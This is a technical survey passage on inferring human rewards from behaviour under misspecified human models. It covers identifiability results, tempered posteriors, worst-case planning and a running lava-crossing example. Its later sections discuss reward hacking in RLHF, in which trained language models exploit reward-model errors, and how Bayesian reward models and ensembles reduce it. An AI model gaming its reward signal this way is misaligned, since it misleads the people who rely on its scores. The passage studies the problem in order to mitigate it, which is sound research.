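Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system with enough data to predict everything a person will do. They split the person into a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. The system's task is to infer the reward, but it has data only on the behaviour that the two produce together.

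Without further assumptions, every reward fits the observed behaviour, because the person's planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Whatever the system then does on the person's behalf, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual remedy for such problems is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then construct three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

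- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does, mistakes included, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of the three absurd explanations can be written as a program only a few lines longer than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation must also reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than that description. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

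We can also turn a realistic explanation into another one by reversing the sign of the reward and replacing the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Both explanations produce the same behaviour, and the second program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who is fairly good at getting what she wants from one who wants the opposite and is just as bad at getting it.

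These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The realistic explanation would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The lava example is a small case of this problem. The human is either a tester or a forgetful designer, and either may or may not mind lava, which gives four combinations. A tester who minds lava is silent with probability 0.1, while silence has probability 0.9 in the other three combinations. More silence is therefore evidence against the tester who minds lava, but it can't distinguish between the other three. Lava is harmful in one of those three, so model averaging settles on a probability of one third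 that lava is harmful.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a system needs some too, because it can't learn them from behaviour.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested some candidate assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough alone, because the mirror-image person also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that her true reward is known in some of the tasks.

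Their simulations show what happens without such an addition. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator on grid maps. When it started from scratch, it predicted 72.4% of the demonstrator's moves on new maps, more than any other version, but a robot that used its inferred rewards got only 2.6% of the available reward. An exact planning algorithm with the right assumptions predicted 25.7% of the moves and recovered 98.1% of the reward. Prediction accuracy is an imperfect measure because several moves are often equally good, but a builder who used it to choose between versions would have picked nearly the worst one.

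In the lava example, assuming that the designer is close to optimal would make the inference worse. A forgetful designer who minds lava has written a poor proxy, so this assumption counts against the combination of a forgetful designer and harmful lava. Knowing some people's true rewards works better because it can reveal forgetfulness.

Steinhardt and Evans mention another possible assumption, that people's choices reflect their values more closely after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. A system that assumed this would give more weight to what Bob decides about smoking after such reflection. They consider turning this into a practical and safe algorithm an open problem.

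### The case for better human models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They set aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that a system with a perfect human model could recover the reward, then ask how far off the inferred reward can be if the model is slightly wrong.

When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still, in the worst case, lead the system to infer a badly wrong reward. The proof constructs a person who is much more likely to choose the exact actions in the data, but only under the true reward. The affected range around each action is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, because she would have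 to be biased towards the exact actions that the system happened to record.

Their main positive result is a bound on the average squared error of the inferred reward:

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, both taken at the true reward. The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. With plenty of data, the model's average log loss at the true reward exceeds the best achievable by exactly the divergence, so the best-fitting reward can improve on it by no more than that. If the true reward is a distance d from the best-fitting one, its loss is higher by at least (c/2) × d², so d² can't exceed 2/c times the divergence. For example, if c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2.

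The bound requires c to be positive, which holds when the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameter, has a single peak and curves enough everywhere. This condition can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The bound also doesn't cover the lava example. A designer who never thinks about lava writes the same proxies whatever she feels about it, so even a perfect model of her couldn't recover her attitude. The system can't rely on the divergence to detect the error, because the divergence depends on the true reward. It is 0.105 per proxy if lava is harmless and 2.303 if lava is harmful. A system that believes lava is harmless would calculate 0.105, and its model would appear nearly right.

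Hong and colleagues then found in two settings that a small error in the human model led to a small error in the inferred reward. On grid maps, the system inferred the value of reaching a goal from the behavior of a simulated person who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, it inferred where a player was trying to land.

They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, used it to generate data, and changed the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play to the imitation. The error in the reward fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small remaining mistake in the model caused a large error in the reward.

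These experiments support using better human models, but the conditions were favourable. The system had to infer only one number each time, and in the test with human data the model moved directly towards the right answer. Someone improving a model doesn't know the right answer, and may correct one error but leave another, as in Milli and Dragan's example.

With an accurate model of a person's bias, a system can learn more from her choices than from a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so a system that knows she is an optimist can learn which reward is larger.

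### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the human model still leave the conclusions exactly right, given unlimited data. Their stricter standard for this requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while their weaker one requires only that the two rewards agree on which policies are best.

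| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | none | none |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | a wrong β | any, if she takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |

Suppose a person likes tea best, then coffee, then water. Out of habit, she chooses tea 50% of the time, water 30% and coffee 20%. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that she likes tea best, so it passes the weaker standard. But it also infers that she prefers water to coffee, an error that no change to β corrects, so it will serve her water when the tea runs out.

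Skalse and Abate note that any behaviour that gives every action some probability is exactly what the Boltzmann model predicts under some reward. If the hypothesis space contains every possible reward, the model therefore fits such behaviour perfectly even when it is wrong, and no test of fit can detect the error. The model can fail to fit when the list of rewards is short, as in Bobu and colleagues' robots, or when one reward has to explain the same person's behaviour in several environments. Even then, the builder can't tell from the misfit whether to change the reward or the human model.

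Nearly all models also fail if the system is wrong about how heavily the person discounts later rewards. Suppose she discounts by 20% per step. A reward of 2 in five steps is then worth 0.66 to her now, so she takes a reward of 1 now instead. A system that assumes a discount of 2% infers that the later reward is at most 1.11. The same kind of failure occurs when the system is wrong about how actions change the world.

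These theorems require exact agreement, but Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount rate to lead to nearly correct conclusions. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount, though this bound can be very weak. With five possible actions, a maximum reward of 3 and discounts of 2% and 3% per step, the bound guarantees only that the divergence is at most 500. Their experiments, in which the decline was gradual, are better evidence.

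### Learning from people with known rewards

If researchers know what some people want, those people's behaviour can show how people turn wants into actions. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who were impatient, overconfident, underconfident or optimal, some of whom acted with random noise. They trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A robot using the inferred rewards got 89.5% of the available reward on average. With the same kind of network, it got 79.7% under an assumption of Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% under an assumption of optimal behaviour.

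However, the network planned poorly. With an optimal demonstrator, it recovered 86.9% of the reward, while the exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning people's biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this loss by training a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark for every kind of simulated person. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that with enough data it infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows, if the network is flexible enough and people behave the same way in training and in use.

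The method can also learn from behaviour that doesn't attempt the task. In one simulation, a robot arm reached towards where it wanted an object to go, without picking the object up. A second robot learned from such gestures to move the object most of the way to the goal, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is the goal itself. A robot that knew the true reward scored 0.90, and robots that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

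These results required a lot of labelled data: 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations with known rewards. When the labelled situations didn't cover everywhere a robot might go, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit. For example, if none of them contained lava, the network would have no basis for judging lava. All the behaviour was simulated.

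In the lava example, a few known rewards could help a lot. Suppose the tester model and the forgetful model, in which the designer is silent with probability 0.9, have equal priors, and that volunteers write proxies the way the designer does. If a volunteer known to mind lava writes a proxy that doesn't mention it, the probability of that silence is 0.1 under the tester model and 0.9 under the forgetful model, so the odds become 9:1 in favour of the forgetful model. A second such volunteer makes them 81:1. The probability that lava is harmful, given the designer's own three silent proxies, then rises from 33% to 49.7%, close to the correct 50%. Ten more silent proxies from the designer would have left it at 33%. Volunteers who don't mind lava wouldn't help either, because their silence is equally likely under both models.

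### People who are still learning

A person's skill can change while the system observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. The paper examines what a system can infer from her choices under two models of how she learns.

In the first, the system knows only that she has "no regret", meaning that her average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. It can learn which option is best by assuming that it is her most recent choice. But it can't learn how much she likes the others. If she watches only thrillers, she may dislike everything else or like every genre equally, and her behaviour is the same in both cases.

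In the second model, she makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her own estimates of how much she likes each genre, and these estimates approach the truth. The system can then recover her preferences from how often she chooses each option:

difference in reward = (1/β) × ln(ratio of the two frequencies).

If β is 1 and she chooses 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, the system infers that thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort these figures, but less and less as she keeps watching. She also has to keep choosing the genres she likes less, because the system learns how she ranks them from these mistakes.

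A changing level of skill doesn't prevent reward inference, but the system still needs the right model of how the person learns. A designer who discovers lava halfway through her drafts starts to penalise it, so the change is visible. But the system can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she has noticed lava for the first time or has changed her mind about it.

### Which errors a system can detect

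| Error | Can behaviour reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | yes, with enough choices, if the rewards have a fixed scale | choices by people whose rewards are known |
| Copied drafts treated as independent | only if the designer's treatment of lava varies | her editing history |
| Systematic bias | sometimes, but an unusual reward may fit equally well | questions with known correct answers |
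| True reward missing from the list | sometimes, unless a listed reward happens to fit | more varied situations, or asking what is missing |
| Wrong test maps | not if every proxy is silent | a record of the tests, or asking the designer |
| A habit mistaken for a value | not if the habit is the same everywhere | choices after reflection, with an assumption about what they mean |

If a wrong β goes undetected because the rewards have no fixed scale, it does little harm. An undetected error about the test maps is more serious because it leads the robot to cross the lava.

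A person's answer to a question is also evidence and needs its own likelihood. If Bob is in denial about smoking, he may say that he values it. Questions of fact are safer than questions about values. A designer may not know how much she would mind every possible accident, but she can probably say whether any of her test maps contained lava. If none did, the system can correct its model without asking her about her values.

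Exponents tuned on predictions, model weights, fitted values of β and residual hypotheses all depend on errors that show up in behaviour. They can help when a designer's choices are noisier than the model expects or when no listed reward explains a demonstration. But when a robot lacks the right feature and a correlated one fits, they can make the robot more confident. They can also work on hidden errors if the builder tunes them on people whose rewards are known, rather than on more behaviour from the same designer.

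Coarsening and an exponent that the builder fixes in advance can be applied even if the data don't reveal that the likelihood is wrong. A literal fallback can too if the system always uses it, but if poor predictions trigger it, the error has to show in the data.

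## What each remedy costs in action

A remedy can improve a system's probabilities without changing what it does. When it does change behaviour, it usually makes the system give up some reward to avoid an outcome it is unsure about, and researchers disagree about how much of this caution is worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case. Mindermann and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, instead had their system maximise expected reward and gave it questions to ask.

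### When a wider posterior changes nothing

In inverse reward design, the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, so its expected reward is

E[weights · features of the route] = E[weights] · features of the route.

A system that maximises expected reward therefore needs only the average weights. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same action, even if one is ten times as wide. The same is true of many reward models for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the score of an answer as a weighted sum of features computed by the network. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features.

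Alice, the flight buyer, would pay $5 to avoid a layover, but the system's faulty model of her puts the figure at $3. Suppose a nonstop flight costs $4 more than one with a layover. After 16 observations, the ordinary posterior has a standard deviation of $1, and tempering with an exponent of 0.25 doubles it to $2. Under either posterior, the nonstop has an expected net value to Alice of −$1, so the system books the flight with the layover, although the nonstop would have left her $1 better off.

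The tempered posterior's extra width matters if the program can ask Alice what she would pay. Her answer changes the booking only if it is above $4. The expected gain from asking is about 8 cents under the ordinary posterior and about 40 cents under the tempered one. If answering takes time that Alice values at 20 cents, the program asks only when it uses the tempered posterior.

Tempering can also shift the mean when the prior still has influence. The lava example has only two candidate rewards, so the mean and the spread both depend on P(harmful). After three silent proxies, an exponent of 0.25 raises P(harmful) from 0.14% to 16.1%, which lowers the expected value of crossing from 1.97 to −1.55.

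The experiments by Mindermann and colleagues show how much asking questions can achieve without any risk aversion. Their program shows the designer a few reward functions and asks which is best. In Alice's case, one would lead to buying an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight. The program picks questions whose answers it can't predict, except where the only reason is that the designer would answer at random.

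In simulated tests, the program always planned with the average reward. After as few as five small, randomly chosen questions, it did better in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and it did better still when it chose the questions itself. But the simulated designer answered exactly as the program's human model assumed, so these tests don't show how well the questions work when that model is wrong.

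### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of finding the worst case among the candidate rewards that their robot draws from the posterior. One takes the minimum over whole routes:

choose the route that maximises min over candidates (total reward of the route).

The other takes it separately at each time step:

choose the route that maximises sum over steps (min over candidates of the reward at that step).

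Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice. One candidate gives lava −20 and ice +2, while another gives lava +2 and ice −20. The route totals −18 under both, so the first version scores it at −18. The second version uses the lowest value for each cell, −20, and scores the route at −40, although its total is not that low under any candidate.

In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. The researchers suspect this was because the robot had only a limited sample of candidates. The whole-route version needs a single candidate that is pessimistic about every dangerous terrain to score a route correctly, while the step-by-step version can use a different candidate for each terrain.

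Sampling also lets the width of the posterior affect behaviour. With three silent proxies and ordinary Bayes, 100 samples have a 13% chance of including a candidate under which lava is harmful. Tempering with an exponent of 0.5 raises this chance to 97%. If the sample includes no such candidate, lava is harmless even in the sample's worst case, and the robot crosses. A robot that maximises expected reward crosses with either posterior.

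The worst case also depends on which option counts as zero, as in the lava example. A worst-case rule chooses that option unless another is better under every candidate, so the choice of default behaviour is very important.

The main drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Suppose an unfamiliar object is equally likely to be worth 100 or −1. Its expected value is 49.5, but a worst-case planner leaves it alone because of the −1. The robot can also give up too much to avoid lava. If only one designer in 1,000 minded lava, crossing it would lose 0.02 per trip on average, but the robot would give up 2 on almost every trip to avoid it.

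### A formula between the average and the worst case

Language-model training usually maximises expected reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original one. A large λ keeps the model close to the original. (In the earlier formula for gentle optimisation, λ multiplied the reward, so it had the opposite effect.)

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out what number should replace the reward in this training when the reward is uncertain. They call it the effective reward:

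effective reward = ±λ × ln E[exp(±reward ÷ λ)].

The plus sign gives an optimistic version. If the reward is known, the best trained model picks each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward ÷ λ). If the reward is uncertain, the plus version averages this exponential over the reward's possible values. High rewards raise the average more than low ones reduce it, so the effective reward is at least as high as the mean, and uncertainty makes an answer more attractive.

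The minus sign gives a pessimistic version. It corresponds to an adversary who can replace the system's beliefs about the reward with worse ones, but incurs a penalty of λ times the divergence between the two. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward by exp(−reward ÷ λ) and rescaling, which shifts weight towards low values. The effective reward is the expected reward under the new beliefs plus the penalty, and it never exceeds the original mean.

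Suppose an answer is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. At λ = 1, its effective reward is 1.43 with the plus sign and 0.57 with the minus sign. At λ = 10, both are close to the mean of 1. At λ = 0.1, they are 1.93 and 0.07, close to the best and worst cases.

If the reward has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes very simple. For any number t, a normal distribution has

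E[exp(t × reward)] = exp(tμ + t²σ²/2).

For the minus sign, t is −1/λ, so the logarithm of the expectation is −μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²). Multiplying by −λ gives

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2λ).

The same steps with the plus sign give μ + σ²/(2λ). Uncertainty about the reward therefore adds a penalty or bonus proportional to the variance, depending on the sign.

With plenty of data, tempering changes the posterior variance but hardly moves the mean. An exponent of 0.5 therefore doubles the penalty that a pessimistic system applies for variance and the bonus that an optimistic system gives it, but has little effect on a system that uses only the mean.

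The normal formula can be misleading when the posterior isn't normal. For the answer worth 0 or 2, it gives −4 at λ = 0.1, although the answer can't be worth less than 0. It can also greatly overvalue actions that carry a small chance of disaster. After an ordinary Bayesian update on three silent proxies, crossing the lava has a mean value of 1.97 and a variance of 0.66. At λ = 1, the normal formula gives 1.64, so the robot crosses. The exact formula gives −13.4, so the robot goes round.

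Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles of reward models, because a few models give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. For heavy-tailed distributions, they suggest rules based on the worst few percent of cases. In the lava example, the average over the worst 5% of cases is +1.40 with ordinary Bayes and −13.7 with an exponent of 0.5, so under this rule tempering makes the robot go around the lava.

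The paper is purely theoretical. It uses the same λ for the adversary and for the penalty on leaving the original model, but notes that a builder could choose a different value for each. No choice of λ helps if the posterior is confidently wrong, as Alice's is after many observations, because it has hardly any variance left to penalise.

### What ensembles and Bayesian reward models achieve

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built a reward model that scores an answer by multiplying the strength of each of 1,024 learned features by a weight that is the same for all answers. The model represents uncertainty by giving these strengths and weights probability distributions instead of fixed values. None of them can be negative, and the prior pushes most towards zero so that the model relies on few features.

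The table compares the method with a standard reward model and an ensemble of three standard models, all built from the small language model Gemma 2B. It shows how often each scored the right answer higher. RewardBench is a separate benchmark that tests reward models on new kinds of questions.

| Training comparisons | Test | One standard model | Ensemble of three | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
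| 40,000 | held-out data | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| 40,000 | RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| 400,000 | held-out data | 72.1% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| 400,000 | RewardBench | 68.2% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The ensemble helped only slightly, and on RewardBench it did worse than a single model when both had more data. The Bayesian model's gains were larger, but they shrank with the newer Gemma 2. There, it led a single model on RewardBench by 4.0 points with 40,000 comparisons and by 2.0 points with 400,000. When the researchers randomly swapped a quarter of the 40,000 labels, it still scored higher on RewardBench than the standard model, 67.6% to 61.1%.

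Systematic errors are a harder test. On a set of questions where the worse answers are longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the standard model and 0.123 for the Bayesian one. But the Bayesian model's accuracy on these questions was about 36%, only 2.7 points above the standard model's, so it still scored the worse answer higher in most pairs.

Duan and colleagues also tested the reward models under optimisation. They generated up to 405 answers per question, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and scored that answer with a stronger reward model. With Gemma 2, the standard model gave its selected answers the highest scores, but the stronger model gave them the lowest. The stronger model scored the Bayesian model's selections highest.

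They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B with the Bayesian reward. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, preferred the trained model's answers 50% of the time and the original's 22%, and the rest were ties. Two human experts who compared 50 pairs preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%. These results show that the training helped, but they don't show that it helped more than training with a standard reward model would have. A second language model trained in the same way improved on most benchmarks but lost 11.8 points on a test of common-sense reasoning.

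The Bayesian model increased reward-model training time by only 1.3% for the 8B model, whereas an ensemble of three requires three full models. The Bayesian model's reward formula has no penalty for uncertainty, so the gains probably come from a better average reward rather than from caution.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why ensembles leave so much reward hacking behind. If J reward models have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

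σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, and averaging any number of models can't lower it below 0.5.

Searching for high scores makes the remaining error worse. If a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the average's error. This bound assumes that the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and it excludes any error shared equally by all answers to a question. With 100 answers, the bound is 3.0 for one model and 2.4 for five. With 10,000 answers, the bound for five models rises to 3.3, which is higher than for one model with 100 answers, so the extra search more than cancels the benefit of the ensemble.

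The models can agree closely and still share an error, as with Alice's layovers. Only an outside measure of quality can reveal that error, but noise in the measure looks the same as an error shared by all the models. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors make it possible to tell the two apart.

According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to combine reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but that the minimum could do worse than the mean if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. Afrin and Shihab add that Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from models that already differed before fine-tuning, though all the members still shared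 some faults. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which using ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to request worked no better than choosing at random. A system that relies on its own uncertainty to decide what to ask may therefore do no better than one that asks at random.

More recent work has not settled which measure of uncertainty to use. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model and found that the best method varied from case to case, but it didn't test any of them in reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward where members of an ensemble disagree and where human annotators disagree. This uses more information, but annotators with the same blind spot would still agree with each other.

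Caution can also increase reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that learn first from existing data and then from new answers. It found that keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second, when the model produces answers unlike those its reward model learned from. Builders usually assume that staying close makes the second stage safer.

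### Tempering in sequential decisions

*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, the source of the earlier toy case, also tests tempering on a large set of searches for the peak of an unknown function. In this setting, tempering is the same as assuming the measurements are noisier, with noise variance σ²/η instead of σ². This widens the posterior and pulls its mean towards the prior.

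The paper derives a bound on total regret, the sum of how far each measured point falls short of the best one. One part of the bound comes from noisy measurements and shrinks as the exponent η falls. Another part comes from pulling the estimates towards the prior and doesn't shrink, so the smallest η isn't always best.

The program in the experiments adjusted η as it went along. It compared its past prediction errors with the uncertainty it had stated beforehand:

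η = √[(average predicted variance + noise variance) ÷ (average predicted variance + average squared error)],

with a maximum of 1. If the predicted variance and noise variance are both 1 and the average squared error is 7, η is 0.5.

The paper compared tempering with ordinary Bayes on 61 test problems, under four kinds of noise and three rules for choosing the next point. Tempering found the better final point more often in nine of these 12 settings, tied in one and lost in two. It helped most with the expected improvement rule, which scores a new point by how likely it is to beat the current best and by how much. Under this rule, with normally distributed noise, tempering won on 39 problems and lost on 17. The results under heavy-tailed noise were mixed.

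The goal of one test with real data was to find the mixture of iron, gallium and palladium with the strongest remaining magnetism. The table gives the best reading after 30 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

| Rule for choosing the next alloy | Ordinary Bayes | Tempered |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to beat the current best | 5.39 | 6.26 |
| Largest expected improvement | 6.21 | 7.26 |
| Extra weight on large improvements | 7.44 | 6.77 |
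| Most informative about the maximum | 6.54 | 6.11 |

Tempering helped the two rules that explore less and hurt the two that already explore a lot. The individual differences are uncertain with so few runs, but the pattern makes sense because tempering widens the posterior, which encourages more exploration.

A bad choice in these experiments wastes one measurement, and the program then receives the result. A robot that explores by crossing lava loses 20, so it needs a safer way to learn. The results therefore support tempering more strongly for choosing questions than for deciding whether to cross.

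### The remedies compared on the lava example

The next table shows what each remedy does after three silent proxies. Losses are measured against the best action for someone who knows whether lava is harmful. The last column gives the most reward the robot would give up for a truthful answer about lava. For a robot that maximises expected reward, this is 20p if it would otherwise cross and 2(1 − p) if it would otherwise go round, where p is the probability it assigns to lava being harmful.

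| Remedy | P(harmful) | Action | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless | Highest price for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bayes) | 0.14% | cross | 20 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Tempering, η = 0.5 | 3.6% | cross | 20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Tempering, η = 0.25 | 16.1% | go round | 0 | 2 | 1.68 |
| Coarsening, a = 1 | 16.1% | go round | 0 | 2 | 1.68 |
| Averaging with a forgetful designer | 33.4% | go round | 0 | 2 | 1.33 |
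| Averaging with a random designer | 12.9% | go round | 0 | 2 | 1.74 |
| Residual hypothesis, 10% | 2.0% | cross | 20 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Literal optimiser | none | cross | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case over both candidates | 0.14% | go round | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct test maps | 50% | go round | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |

If half of the designers who never thought about lava would mind it, crossing loses 10 on average and going round loses 1.

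The stakes change which remedies are good enough. A robot that maximises expected reward crosses if P(harmful) is below gain ÷ (gain + loss). If the penalty for harmful lava is 200 instead of 20, this threshold falls from 9.1% to 1%, so the robots with η = 0.5 and with the residual hypothesis also go round. At a penalty of 2,000, the ordinary Bayesian robot goes round too, and only the literal optimiser still crosses. If the penalty is only 5, the threshold rises to 28.6%, and the robots that temper at 0.25, coarsen or average with a random designer cross too, although going round would still be better on average.

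If the shortcut is valuable enough, avoiding the lava loses more on average than crossing it. Suppose crossing gains 30 when the lava is harmless and still loses 20 when it is harmful. If half of the designers mind lava, going round misses an average gain of 15, while crossing risks an average loss of 10. With these values, every robot in the table crosses except the worst-case planner.

With the original stakes, the number of proxies matters just as much. After one silent proxy, only the literal optimiser crosses, and every other robot goes round. After ten, the robot with η = 0.25 and the robot with the random designer also cross. The robot still goes round with coarsening, averaging with a forgetful designer, worst-case planning or the correct test maps.

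The option to ask changes the ranking again. If asking a question reduces reward by 0.5, the robot with η = 0.5 asks after three proxies instead of crossing, which replaces an average loss of 10 with a certain loss of 0.5. The robots using ordinary Bayes and the residual hypothesis still cross without asking. If the reduction is 0.3, the robot with the residual hypothesis asks too. The worst-case planner never asks, because in its worst case the answer is "harmful" and asking has only reduced its reward.

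A robot can still ask when asking loses more reward than acting without an answer. When asking loses 1.5, the robot with η = 0.25 asks, although going round without asking would lose only 1 on average. The robot that averages with a forgetful designer goes round. Waiting also reduces how much reward a robot will give up for an answer. After ten silent proxies, the robot with η = 0.5 would give up only 0.0003, so it needs the chance to ask early.
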